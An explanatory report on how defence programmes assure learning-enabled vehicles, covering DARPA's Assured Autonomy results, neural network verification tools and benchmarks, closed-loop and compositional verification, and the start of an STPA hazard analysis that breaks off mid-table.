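# Preparing learned autonomy for real-world deployment in defence programmes

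## Learning-enabled military vehicles and the gap between demonstration and deployment

Learned autonomy uses software trained on data, usually neural networks, to let a vehicle perceive its surroundings, choose a course or steer with little human supervision. Armed forces want it for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles because hand-written rules work poorly with camera images and in situations that no programmer foresaw. There is still no settled way to show, before such a vehicle enters service, that it will behave safely.

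The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, set up the Assured Autonomy programme to work on this. Its first phase ended with demonstrations on an aircraft, an off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle. In a January 2020 news release, *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, programme manager Sandeep Neema called the results significant progress. He said that, to be eligible for deployment, the technology still had to mature and scale, cover hazard scenarios better, be robust to environmental change and behave better in contingencies.

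### Where the learned parts sit

An autonomous vehicle runs in a loop. Sensors collect data, perception software uses the data to estimate where the vehicle is and what is in front of it, a planner picks a manoeuvre, and a controller converts the manoeuvre into commands for motors, brakes or rudders. The sensors then take new readings as the vehicle moves. Any of these steps can use a learning-enabled component, which DARPA defines on its *Assured Autonomy* programme page as a component whose behaviour comes from knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process. This definition covers networks that engineers train once and then freeze, as well as those that keep adjusting in the field. A learning-enabled system is a physical system with at least one such component.

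*Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective contractors (Neema, 2017), describes a hypothetical surface ship that has to trail another vessel. One learned component would recognise other craft by sight. Another, trained by trial and reward, would choose the pursuing ship's course, and a third would predict how both ships move. The briefing also compares two braking systems. Engineers can assure the safety of electronic brakes that a driver operates, but in Neema's assessment they cannot do so once the system includes a camera, a neural network that interprets the image and a controller that learns the car's dynamics.

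The running example is the taxiing aircraft from the first phase, whose perception component is a neural network called TaxiNet. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet as a 24-layer network that takes a picture of the taxiway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A controller uses both numbers to steer the aircraft back towards the centreline.

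A hazard is a system state that, together with some condition in the environment, can lead to injury, damage or loss of the mission. Here the state is an aircraft too far from the centreline, and the condition is a nearby pavement edge. For one uncrewed aircraft, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) requires the true cross-track error to stay below 2 metres on either side. The true error can differ from TaxiNet's estimate. Suppose the estimate always equals the true offset *c* plus a constant bias *b*. The controller steers until the estimate reads zero, which happens at *c* = −*b*. A bias of 1.5 metres therefore holds the aircraft 1.5 metres off the line, within the limit, but a bias of 2.5 metres holds it outside the limit even though the estimate reads zero. A single estimate that is wrong by 5 metres may do no harm if the next image corrects it before the aircraft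 has moved sideways. The network's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the hazard, which depends on how the whole vehicle behaves.

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. For this aircraft, it might be marked runways in daylight with a clean camera lens. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. It can occur within the design domain, because the stated conditions can be broader than those in the training data. This would happen if the engineers photographed runways only in the morning and the aircraft then taxied in late afternoon, with long shadows across the line.

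### Why traditional software assurance does not carry over

The established reference for airborne software is DO-178C, a civil standard. It also matters to defence programmes: Collins Aerospace, leader of one of the programme's research teams, points out that military acquisition processes refer to civil certification. Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements for the system, break them down into low-level requirements, and write code for each. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must drive every decision in the code to each possible outcome. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for.

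Two parts of this process fail when the software is a neural network. The first is traceability, the ability to follow a requirement down to the code that fulfils it. TaxiNet's last layers before the output include one of 100 neurons and one of 50, and fully connecting them takes 5,000 numerical weights. These weights were set by training, and none of them represents "stay within 2 metres", so an inspector cannot tell from reading them whether the aircraft will do so. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) places the problem a step earlier, arguing that where engineers need a neural network, they typically cannot turn the requirement into low-level ones. For example, nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a centreline looks like. Neema summarised the point as "Data is the specification!" on a slide for a January 2021 panel, published in ARLIS's *Should You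 Rely on That AI?* (2021).

Coverage fails for a different reason. The code of a trained network consists of a few routines that multiply inputs by weights, add constants and apply a fixed function, and those routines run in full whatever the image shows. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test case can therefore reach 100% structural coverage. Researchers tried counting neurons instead of lines, treating a neuron as covered once some test input activates it, but this measure is also easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and its own tests found corner-case behaviour beyond that point. Darren Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, argued in a 2023 talk that structural coverage of a network cannot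 reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

DARPA calls machine learning techniques "inherently unpredictable", but Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, reject that description. They argue that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, and that the difficulty is that its logic comes from correlations in data rather than from requirements written by a person. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, concluded that the newer coverage measures for neural networks cannot give the confidence that requirements-based coverage gives for ordinary software, though some methods partly meet the same aims.

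How much of an obstacle this is in practice depends on the network. Cofer thought that a small network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for highly critical functions, if there were a rigorous process for managing data, and evidence that the network had no unintended behaviour. He excluded networks that take images as input. That exclusion covers TaxiNet and many of the perception components that military vehicles would carry.

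More ordinary testing would not solve the problem either. Neema cited a RAND Corporation report to show that traditional testing would require 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. DARPA also says that existing standards are written for systems that stop changing once they are in service.

### The programme's answer: continual assurance

Assured Autonomy aimed at what DARPA calls continual assurance. Engineers assure the system's safety and correct function provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring, updating and re-evaluating that judgement while the system operates and its environment changes. The briefing of 2017 divided the work into four technical areas:

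1. Design for Assurance: tools to design and verify learning-enabled systems, through mathematical proof and through simulation that provokes unexpected behaviour.
2. Assurance Monitoring and Control: run-time monitors, which check during operation whether a component or the whole vehicle is behaving acceptably, and ways to enforce safety limits.
3. Dynamic Assurance: assurance cases that software can re-evaluate during operation. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
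4. Integration and Experimentation Platforms: the vehicles, simulators and test problems on which the other teams had to try their tools.

Conditional evidence, a label used in Neema's diagrams, connects the areas. Suppose an analysis shows that the taxiing aircraft stays within its 2 metres provided the camera image resembles the training images. That finding supports the safety claim only while the condition holds, so a monitor has to check the condition during every taxi run. When the condition fails, the aircraft needs another way to stay safe. Part of the evidence for safety therefore has to come from the vehicle in operation instead of the design office. The safety argument also depends on the monitor, because if it misses the change, the argument relies on evidence that no longer applies.

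DARPA planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, ending with a capstone demonstration. It set illustrative numerical targets that became harder with each phase. C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self-piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017) gave 2022 as the planned finish. The rules barred any company that supplied a test platform from also winning a contract to build assurance tools, which partly separated the developers from the people who evaluated their work. That separation looks weaker for the ground vehicle, because Neema's 2021 slides list HRL Laboratories, a research company, both among the developers of verification tools and alongside the Army on the platform side.

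### What DARPA reported from Phase 1

The aircraft trial is the best documented of the three. Boeing supplied a small test aircraft and a simulation rig built around the X-Plane flight simulator. Neema had earlier told Inside Defense that the company's testbeds included a modified Cessna. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT supplied the assurance tools. Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a design-time toolkit for analysing systems that contain machine learning. The researchers also built what DARPA calls an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects anomalous inputs during operation and selects a safe response.

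During the live exercise, by DARPA's account, the tools detected an obstacle in the taxiing aircraft's path and routed the aircraft around it. When someone degraded or obscured the camera feed, the tools detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace reports that its Phase 1 demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform used a learned component with a simulated defect. Because a team that plants a fault knows roughly what its monitor has to catch, the result shows that the architecture can intervene, but not how often it would catch a fault nobody had thought of. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched Boeing's experimental system in simulation and found faults that nobody had planted, with the aircraft leaving the runway entirely under some conditions.

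The ground trial used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL first used its tools to find scenarios in which the learned software might misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that these led to unsafe behaviour. The team then worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center to test the real vehicle, which had to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. Its learned component sorted the points from a laser scanner into ground and not-ground, and anything rising from the ground plane was treated as a possible obstacle. DARPA reports that the approach satisfied mathematically verified correctness properties and performed significantly better than a baseline system, but does not give the size of the improvement or describe the baseline.

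Teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects seafloor infrastructure. It had to follow a set path without a prior map of the area, and learned components helped with both perception and control. According to DARPA, the vehicle needed only basic guidance where operators would previously have written detailed multi-step instructions, and it combined several missions into one. DARPA says time and energy use fell "significantly" but again gives no figure.

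All this evidence comes from the sponsor, DARPA. It published no count of runs, no failure or false-alarm rates and no list of the weather, light or terrain in which the vehicles operated, so outsiders cannot tell whether a method worked on most attempts or only in the demonstration. The programme did reach physical trials earlier than in the 2017 briefing's sample schedule, which kept the early phases in simulation and left physical trials to the last. The aircraft and the MRZR both ran on real hardware in Phase 1. The programme showed that the pieces could work together on a moving vehicle, but the public record does not show how reliably they did so.

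### The work still outstanding in January 2020

Each item on Neema's list describes a different reason why a vehicle that performs well in a demonstration may not become usable.

Maturation means turning research prototypes into tools that engineers outside the original team can use in normal design work. Scalability means handling larger systems. TaxiNet outputs two numbers for one task at taxiing speed, whereas a fielded aircraft might combine several learned components with many more variables, and verification effort can grow much faster than the vehicle's complexity.

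Hazard coverage is the share of relevant hazards and scenarios that analysis or testing has examined, by a stated measure. In Phase 1, the aircraft faced an obstacle and a degraded camera. Other possible hazards include worn paint, standing water, a crossing vehicle, glare at the moment of a turn, and any combination of these. Calculating the share also requires a complete list of hazards and scenarios, which nobody has for an open environment.

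The aim of robustness to environmental change is to keep operating despite a problem, rather than only detect it. An aircraft that stops whenever shadows lengthen is safe because its monitor is effective, but its fragile perception component makes it of little use late in the afternoon.

The last item concerns the contingency response, or what the system does after a fault, an unexpected condition or a monitor alarm. Stopping was the safest choice when the test aircraft lost its camera, but on an active runway a stationary aircraft is an obstacle for the next one. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists keeping the aircraft on the runway and minimising unnecessary stops as joint aims. These aims conflict because a more sensitive monitor prevents more runway excursions but also causes more unnecessary stops.

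### What is public about Phases 2 and 3

Few public documents cover the programme after this point. In May 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office published an entry on it, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which restates the aims and contains no results. No final evaluation of Phases 2 and 3 appears to be public. One may exist in restricted form or somewhere obscure, but no open document currently shows whether the programme met its targets or closed the four gaps.

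The closest thing to an overall assessment of Assured Autonomy is a few paragraphs in DARPA's call for proposals for a successor programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). DARPA describes Assured Autonomy as ongoing and credits it with verification tools, monitoring and recovery methods, and a framework for assurance cases. It also acknowledges two limits. Engineers can now find defects in learned components faster, but they can only repair them by retraining, which may not remove the defect. Monitors with a fallback keep a vehicle safe, but frequent use of the fallback compromises the mission. DARPA had a reason to stress these shortcomings because it was asking for new ideas, but they closely match the January 2020 list, and robustness and contingency behaviour were still open problems more than two years later.

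Work by the same companies continued. Cofer's 2023 slides present a collision-avoidance demonstration with Boeing test aircraft, in which run-time assurance software chose between a neural network's plan and a backup planner's. The slides do not link the demonstration to a particular DARPA phase. In 2025, Boeing was testing automated taxiing at a NASA site in California on a single-engine Cessna, whose pilots kept their hands largely off the controls while engineers sent digital commands from a nearby trailer (Boeing, 2025). Boeing intends this work for future commercial jetliners, and the test is evidence about automated taxiing in general, but not necessarily about a learned component.

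## Scaling verification from one neural network to a whole vehicle

Formal verification can prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody has tried. This makes it the strongest design-time evidence available for a component whose weights do not trace back to requirements. However, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. It grows further when the network steers a vehicle, because each decision changes the situation in which the network makes the next one.

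### What a proof about a network states

A verification question consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of permitted outputs. The claim is that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. Much of the research uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, for which researchers have verified about 50 such claims. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, gives the example that the system should raise no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Here *X* is a range of distances and speeds. For an image classifier, *X* is usually one photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount at each pixel, and *Y* contains the outputs that leave the label unchanged.

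The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*), or no result before it times out. A proof covers only inputs in *X* and does not show that *Y* was the right requirement.

A very small network shows where the difficulty comes from. Its hidden units apply the function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Let the input *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

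*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each term and adds the ranges. Each term lies in [0, 1], so the computed range for *y* is [0, 2]. This range neither proves the requirement nor produces a counterexample. The bound is loose because *y* = 2 would need *x* to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second at the same time.

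Splitting on the sign of *x* removes the slack. If *x* is zero or positive, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*, which lies in [0, 1]. If *x* is negative, the first term is zero and *y* = −*x*, which also lies in [0, 1]. Together the two cases give the true range, [0, 1], so the requirement holds.

Each split settles whether a unit is on or off. A network with *n* such units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and an exact method may have to examine a large share of them. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Exact verification is feasible because most patterns cannot occur for a given *X*. But Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, point out that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the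 worst case.

### Bounding first and splitting when necessary

Current tools delay the splitting by using better bounds. Linear bound propagation encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two constants. If the input *z* of a ReLU unit ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, its output never rises above the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the example *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so

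ReLU(*x*) ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2.

Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves *y* ≤ 1, the exact upper limit, without any split. The lines preserve both terms' dependence on the same *x*.

They still leave some slack. At *x* = 0 the upper line for the first unit stands at 0.5, while the unit itself outputs 0. In a deep network each layer inherits the slack of the layers before it, and the final bound may again be too loose. Tools therefore combine the bounds with a search called branch and bound:

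1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole of *X*. If they fall inside *Y*, the claim is proved.
2. If they do not, search *X* for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient towards a violation.
3. If none turns up, divide the problem, either by cutting *X* into smaller regions or by fixing one undecided unit as on in one branch and off in the other.
4. Compute new bounds for each branch, drop the branches that are now proved, and continue with the rest.

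The exponential growth remains, but it affects only the units that the bounds leave undecided. Graphics processors also handle many branches at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year's best tools again used this combination. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the final result.

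### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for neural network verification tools. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

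In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, and without that benchmark the share falls to 91%. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table gives α,β-CROWN's results on those closest to vehicles and cameras.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved | Proofs / counterexamples |
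|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 139 / 47 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with a generative model replacing the camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 59 / 1 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% | 45 / 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 123 / 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 127 / 33 |
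| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% | 0 / 36 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 18 / 0 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark (extended track) | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 100% | 0 / 6 |

Verification of small networks with a few numerical inputs has improved greatly. The original ACAS Xu analyses took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

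For larger networks, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the claims about vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Architecture matters because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The width of *X* also matters, and some of the VGG16 claims let only a single pixel vary.

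A question also counts as "solved" when a tool finds a counterexample, which can be much easier than finding a proof. On the Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, every solved question ended in a counterexample, and no tool proved any claim about the traffic-sign networks. The percentages do not estimate how often a tool would succeed on a new military network, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the questions, and for several image benchmarks they removed the easy ones beforehand.

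Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, and the competition included six image classifiers trained this way. On the widely used CIFAR-10 images, the standard-width model trained for the smaller disturbance labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label correct under every permitted disturbance for 66%. For the corresponding model trained for a disturbance four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. Training for provability greatly reduced accuracy. Verification was also still slow, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions despite having 1,000 seconds for each.

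The verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, far more than any competitor. That result deserves caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers, who had filtered out most cases with counterexamples, warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound tool. Many proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations, so its behaviour very close to a limit may differ.

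A verification program that reports only "proved" would give a certification authority weak evidence. Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of having tools output a proof that others can check. The authority could then trust a small checker instead of a large, fast-changing program.

### The defect in Boeing's collision-avoidance network

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, applied these methods to a network that Boeing had trained by reinforcement learning. Marabou, a verification tool, turns each requirement into a satisfiability problem. It searches for an input that meets the stated conditions and produces a forbidden output. If none exists, the requirement holds for every input that meets the conditions. Engineers must express the conditions as linear constraints, which is practical for distances and ranges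 of heading.

Cofer presented one result of each kind. When both aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. But when an oncoming intruder was at the minimum distance, the network did not turn its aircraft away. His slide then lists as open questions how to improve the training and how much of the input space the analysis had covered.

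The second result is a case of unintended behaviour, which structural coverage cannot reveal. Marabou found the defect because somebody had written down what the aircraft should do in that encounter, and it cannot check a requirement that nobody has written.

Both results concern a single decision. Whether the failure to turn would end in a collision depends on what the network commands next and how quickly the aircraft responds.

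### From one decision to a whole encounter

Closed-loop reachability analysis checks the network together with the vehicle's motion. It starts with a set of possible states and computes an enclosure of every state the vehicle could reach by the next decision. It passes that enclosure through the network to find the commands the network might issue, applies them to a model of the vehicle, and repeats. If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, the vehicle is safe for every starting state in the set, up to the chosen time limit.

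The errors in the bounds accumulate because an enclosure that is slightly too large at one step becomes the starting set for the next. If each step makes the set 5% wider than it should be, after 20 steps it is 2.65 times as wide as it should be. Eventually the set overlaps the unsafe region even though no real trajectory enters it, and the analysis becomes inconclusive. Genin and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions and the very large number of states and actions among the main obstacles to verifying collision avoidance. When the vehicle obeys nonlinear differential equations, as aircraft do, the general reachability problem is also undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

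The comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues shows what is possible within these limits. ACAS Xu originally used lookup tables. Its developers reduced these to about 2 gigabytes, then approximated them with 45 neural networks that take up about 5 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. The previous command and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is active.

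The researchers analysed the five networks for aircraft already at the same altitude. Their model had nine state variables, with a new decision every two seconds. They defined ten encounters, including a head-on approach and several from the side, and let the aircraft's starting position vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. The unsafe region began at a horizontal separation of 500 feet.

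Switching between networks also increases the number of sets the analysis must track. If the enclosure is large enough to allow two different commands, the analysis has to follow both. In the paper's illustration, a method that combines every possible command with every set has 781,250 sets after ten steps. Recording which command belongs to which set reduces this to 512, but the number still doubles at every step.

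They also described the sets more precisely, using star sets. A star set consists of a centre point plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, where the weights obey linear constraints. Because all variables share the same weights, the relationships between them are preserved from one layer to the next, as with the shared *x* in the small example. In encounters where the intruder approached from the side, the star-set methods verified the whole area considered, whereas earlier work with intervals had verified only 75% of it.

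Two tools, NNV and nnenum, each proved all ten encounters safe. NNV needed about 39 hours per encounter on average and nnenum 172 seconds. By the paper's conversion, one could run roughly half a million simulations in the time nnenum took, but they would leave the points between the samples unchecked. Much of nnenum's speed advantage came from splitting sets only where necessary and from replacing the nonlinear equations of motion with local linear approximations fitted to simulations, so its proof also depends on the accuracy of those approximations.

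In two of the ten encounters, the two tools issued different commands at one step, and in one of these their simulated positions differed by up to about 1,100 feet. The researchers suspect differences in the numerical solvers or in how each tool implemented the aircraft model. Neither simulation came near a collision, so the verdict did not change, but it could have in a tighter encounter. A proof of this kind always applies to the model of the aircraft rather than the aircraft itself.

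Its scope is also narrow. Both aircraft flew at constant speed and the same altitude, the intruder flew in a straight line, and the networks received exact positions instead of noisy sensor readings. The ten encounters were not intended to cover all situations, and the paper leaves climbing and descending flight to further research.

Another method uses a second network, called a safety certificate, to mark out a region of states, which avoids following the sets through time. Verification must show that every state in the region satisfies the safety constraint and that one control step cannot lead out of the region. If both hold, a system that starts in the region stays safe indefinitely, because the same argument applies at each step. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such questions, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six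 and finding counterexamples to the other six.

Closed-loop verification has attracted fewer tool developers than the analysis of single networks. Its competition, which Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe as complementary to VNN-COMP, had five tools in 2025 and four in 2026. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed the ACAS Xu encounter as a shared test problem for closed-loop verification in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*.

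### Dividing the vehicle into contracts

A vehicle with several learned components is too large to analyse in one piece, so compositional verification divides it into components. Each component gets a contract, which states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs when that assumption holds. Engineers verify each component against its contract and check that its guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the next component. Neema listed architectures of this kind among the programme's research challenges, and the Collins Aerospace team made contracts for components, including learned ones, central to its approach.

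The taxiing aircraft can serve as a simplified example. Its true distance from the centreline is *c*, and the perception network reports *c* + *e*, where *e* is the error. At each step the controller removes half of the reported offset, so the new offset is

*c* − ½(*c* + *e*) = ½*c* − ½*e*.

The perception contract assumes that the image comes from the operational design domain and guarantees an error of at most 1 metre. The controller's contract assumes this error bound and a current offset below 2 metres. The new offset is then below ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 metres, which is still within the 2-metre limit, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. This proves that the aircraft stays within 2 metres for as long as it taxis, without any analysis of the network's internals. The argument holds for perception errors of up to 2 metres and fails for larger ones, which matches the earlier example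 of a constant bias.

Checking components separately can greatly reduce the number of cases to examine. If three components have 1,000 cases each, separate checks cover 3,000 in total, whereas the combined system could have a billion combinations.

Contracts tend to be stricter than safety requires. For example, even one brief, harmless error above 1 metre breaks the perception contract. Engineers can write a finer contract that permits brief errors, but then the controller's proof has to cover sequences of estimates instead of one estimate at a time. The 2023 work on assumption generation for TaxiNet is a step towards such contracts. It starts from the safety requirement and derives the network outputs that would satisfy it.

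### Why camera images resist a contract

The controller's half of the example took two lines of algebra. The perception half is much harder because its assumption, "an image from the operational design domain", has no mathematical definition. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can write the input set as five ranges. For a camera, ranges of pixel values describe every possible picture, and almost all of these are noise with no correct distance to report. Nobody can write a specification that includes every real view of a taxiway, in any light and with any wear on the paint, and excludes everything else. Cofer gives size and requirements as the two reasons perception components are the hardest to verify.

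Researchers therefore prove weaker statements. The most common kind covers small changes to real photographs, which include sensor noise but not a shadow across the centreline. An indoor-robotics benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 comes closer to physical change by letting the camera move, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 questions. But the benchmark allows only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which is less than a moving vehicle's camera travels between two frames.

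The taxiing benchmark in the table uses a different substitute. It reuses a network from Katz and colleagues' *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). A generative model produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's offset, its heading error and two variables for changes in the surroundings. The image goes straight into the controller network, so the combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 questions.

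A proof of this kind holds for every image the generator can produce, but it does not show that these images include what the real camera will see. That is doubtful, because the generator uses only two variables to describe the whole environment. The 60 questions were about whether the network stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear approximation that other methods could then analyse, so they addressed safety only indirectly.

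So for camera-based perception, the guarantee in the contract usually has to rest on tests and monitoring during operation. The controller's proof is still useful, because engineers can use it to work out how large an error the vehicle can tolerate.

### The programme's targets and what public results reach

In 2017 Neema gave illustrative scalability targets for the three phases, and proposers had to devise their own measures in line with them. The targets are for the number of state dimensions, which are the variables needed to describe the system's motion and operating modes, and the number of learning-enabled components. The table lists these targets alongside the closed-loop results above.

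| | State dimensions | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2017 | more than 10 | none |
| Phase 1 target | 20 | 1–2, low complexity |
| Phase 2 target | 40 | 2–4, medium complexity |
| Phase 3 target | 100 | 4–6, high complexity |
| Air-to-air encounters, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | 9 | 5 small networks, one active at a time |
| Safety certificates, Ladner and colleagues | 2–6 | 1 combined network per task |

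VGG16's 150,528 inputs are the pixel values of one image at one moment, so they are not comparable with the targets, which concern a system that moves. Counting only the dimensions of a moving system, the air-to-air study has fewer than half as many as the Phase 1 target. Its five networks also perform the same function, one at a time, so the study is closer to verifying one learned component than five that perceive, plan and steer together.

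No public result appears to show a closed-loop proof with 100 dimensions and four to six complex components. The programme's teams may have come closer by using contracts, which can divide a large system into parts small enough to verify, but they would still have needed a separate guarantee for perception. Using a simpler model can also make it feasible to verify a larger system, but the model is then less realistic. The briefing asked proposers how they would describe this trade-off between model fidelity and the scalability of verification.

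Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, advise defence acquisition staff that methods needing access to a component's internals, such as the provers above, are better suited to single components. For the whole system, methods that observe only inputs and outputs are often better. A defence programme can therefore ask for proofs about small networks with numerical inputs and about controllers with a stated tolerance for perception errors, but it must still rely mainly on testing for the complete vehicle and its cameras.

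## Finding the hazards before a flight or field test

A verification tool such as Marabou can check only requirements that somebody has written down. Hazard analysis produces such requirements. A team decides which outcomes are unacceptable, works out how the vehicle and its operators could cause them, and turns the results into rules for the design or the test procedures. When a component is learned, the team has to do this without being able to read the component's logic.

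### Accidents in which no part breaks

Traditional methods focus on broken parts. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the components one by one and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree, they work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know the failure rates, they can also estimate how often the accident will happen. For example, if a brake pump fails once in 10,000 flights and an independent backup once in 1,000, both fail together about once in 10 million flights.

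This calculation assumes that failures are random. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that software and people do not fail randomly, and that accidents can also come from interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander, sensors on the legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the noise as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, engines and software all worked as designed.

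Errors in a trained network often occur without any component failing. For example, if TaxiNet mistakes the edge of a long shadow for the centreline, there is no failure rate to enter in a fault tree.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify commands that could put the whole system into a dangerous state if given or omitted, then look for why that might happen. The causes can include broken parts, as well as flawed requirements, missing feedback and misunderstandings between operators and software.

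### STPA applied to an aborted landing

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, explains the method using an uncrewed aircraft that lands under an autonomous controller while a remote operator supervises. The controller can order a waveoff, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away.

The analysis begins with the losses that the people responsible want to prevent, such as an injury, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission. The team then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst environmental conditions. One hazard could be "the aircraft is airborne without enough fuel to land". "Fuel gauge failure" does not belong on the list because it is a cause. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must always keep enough fuel to land.

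Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of what commands what and what feedback each receives. The operator commands the autonomous controller, which commands the aircraft, and feedback flows the other way. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of what is happening, and a way of deciding what to do. Commands shown in the diagram may not be obeyed, and feedback may not arrive.

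The team then uses STPA's four categories to ask when each command would be unsafe. Bowers and Thomas work through the second entry in the table, and the other three are illustrative examples.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the waveoff command |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not order a waveoff when another aircraft blocks the landing area |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The controller orders a waveoff when fuel is too low for another approach |
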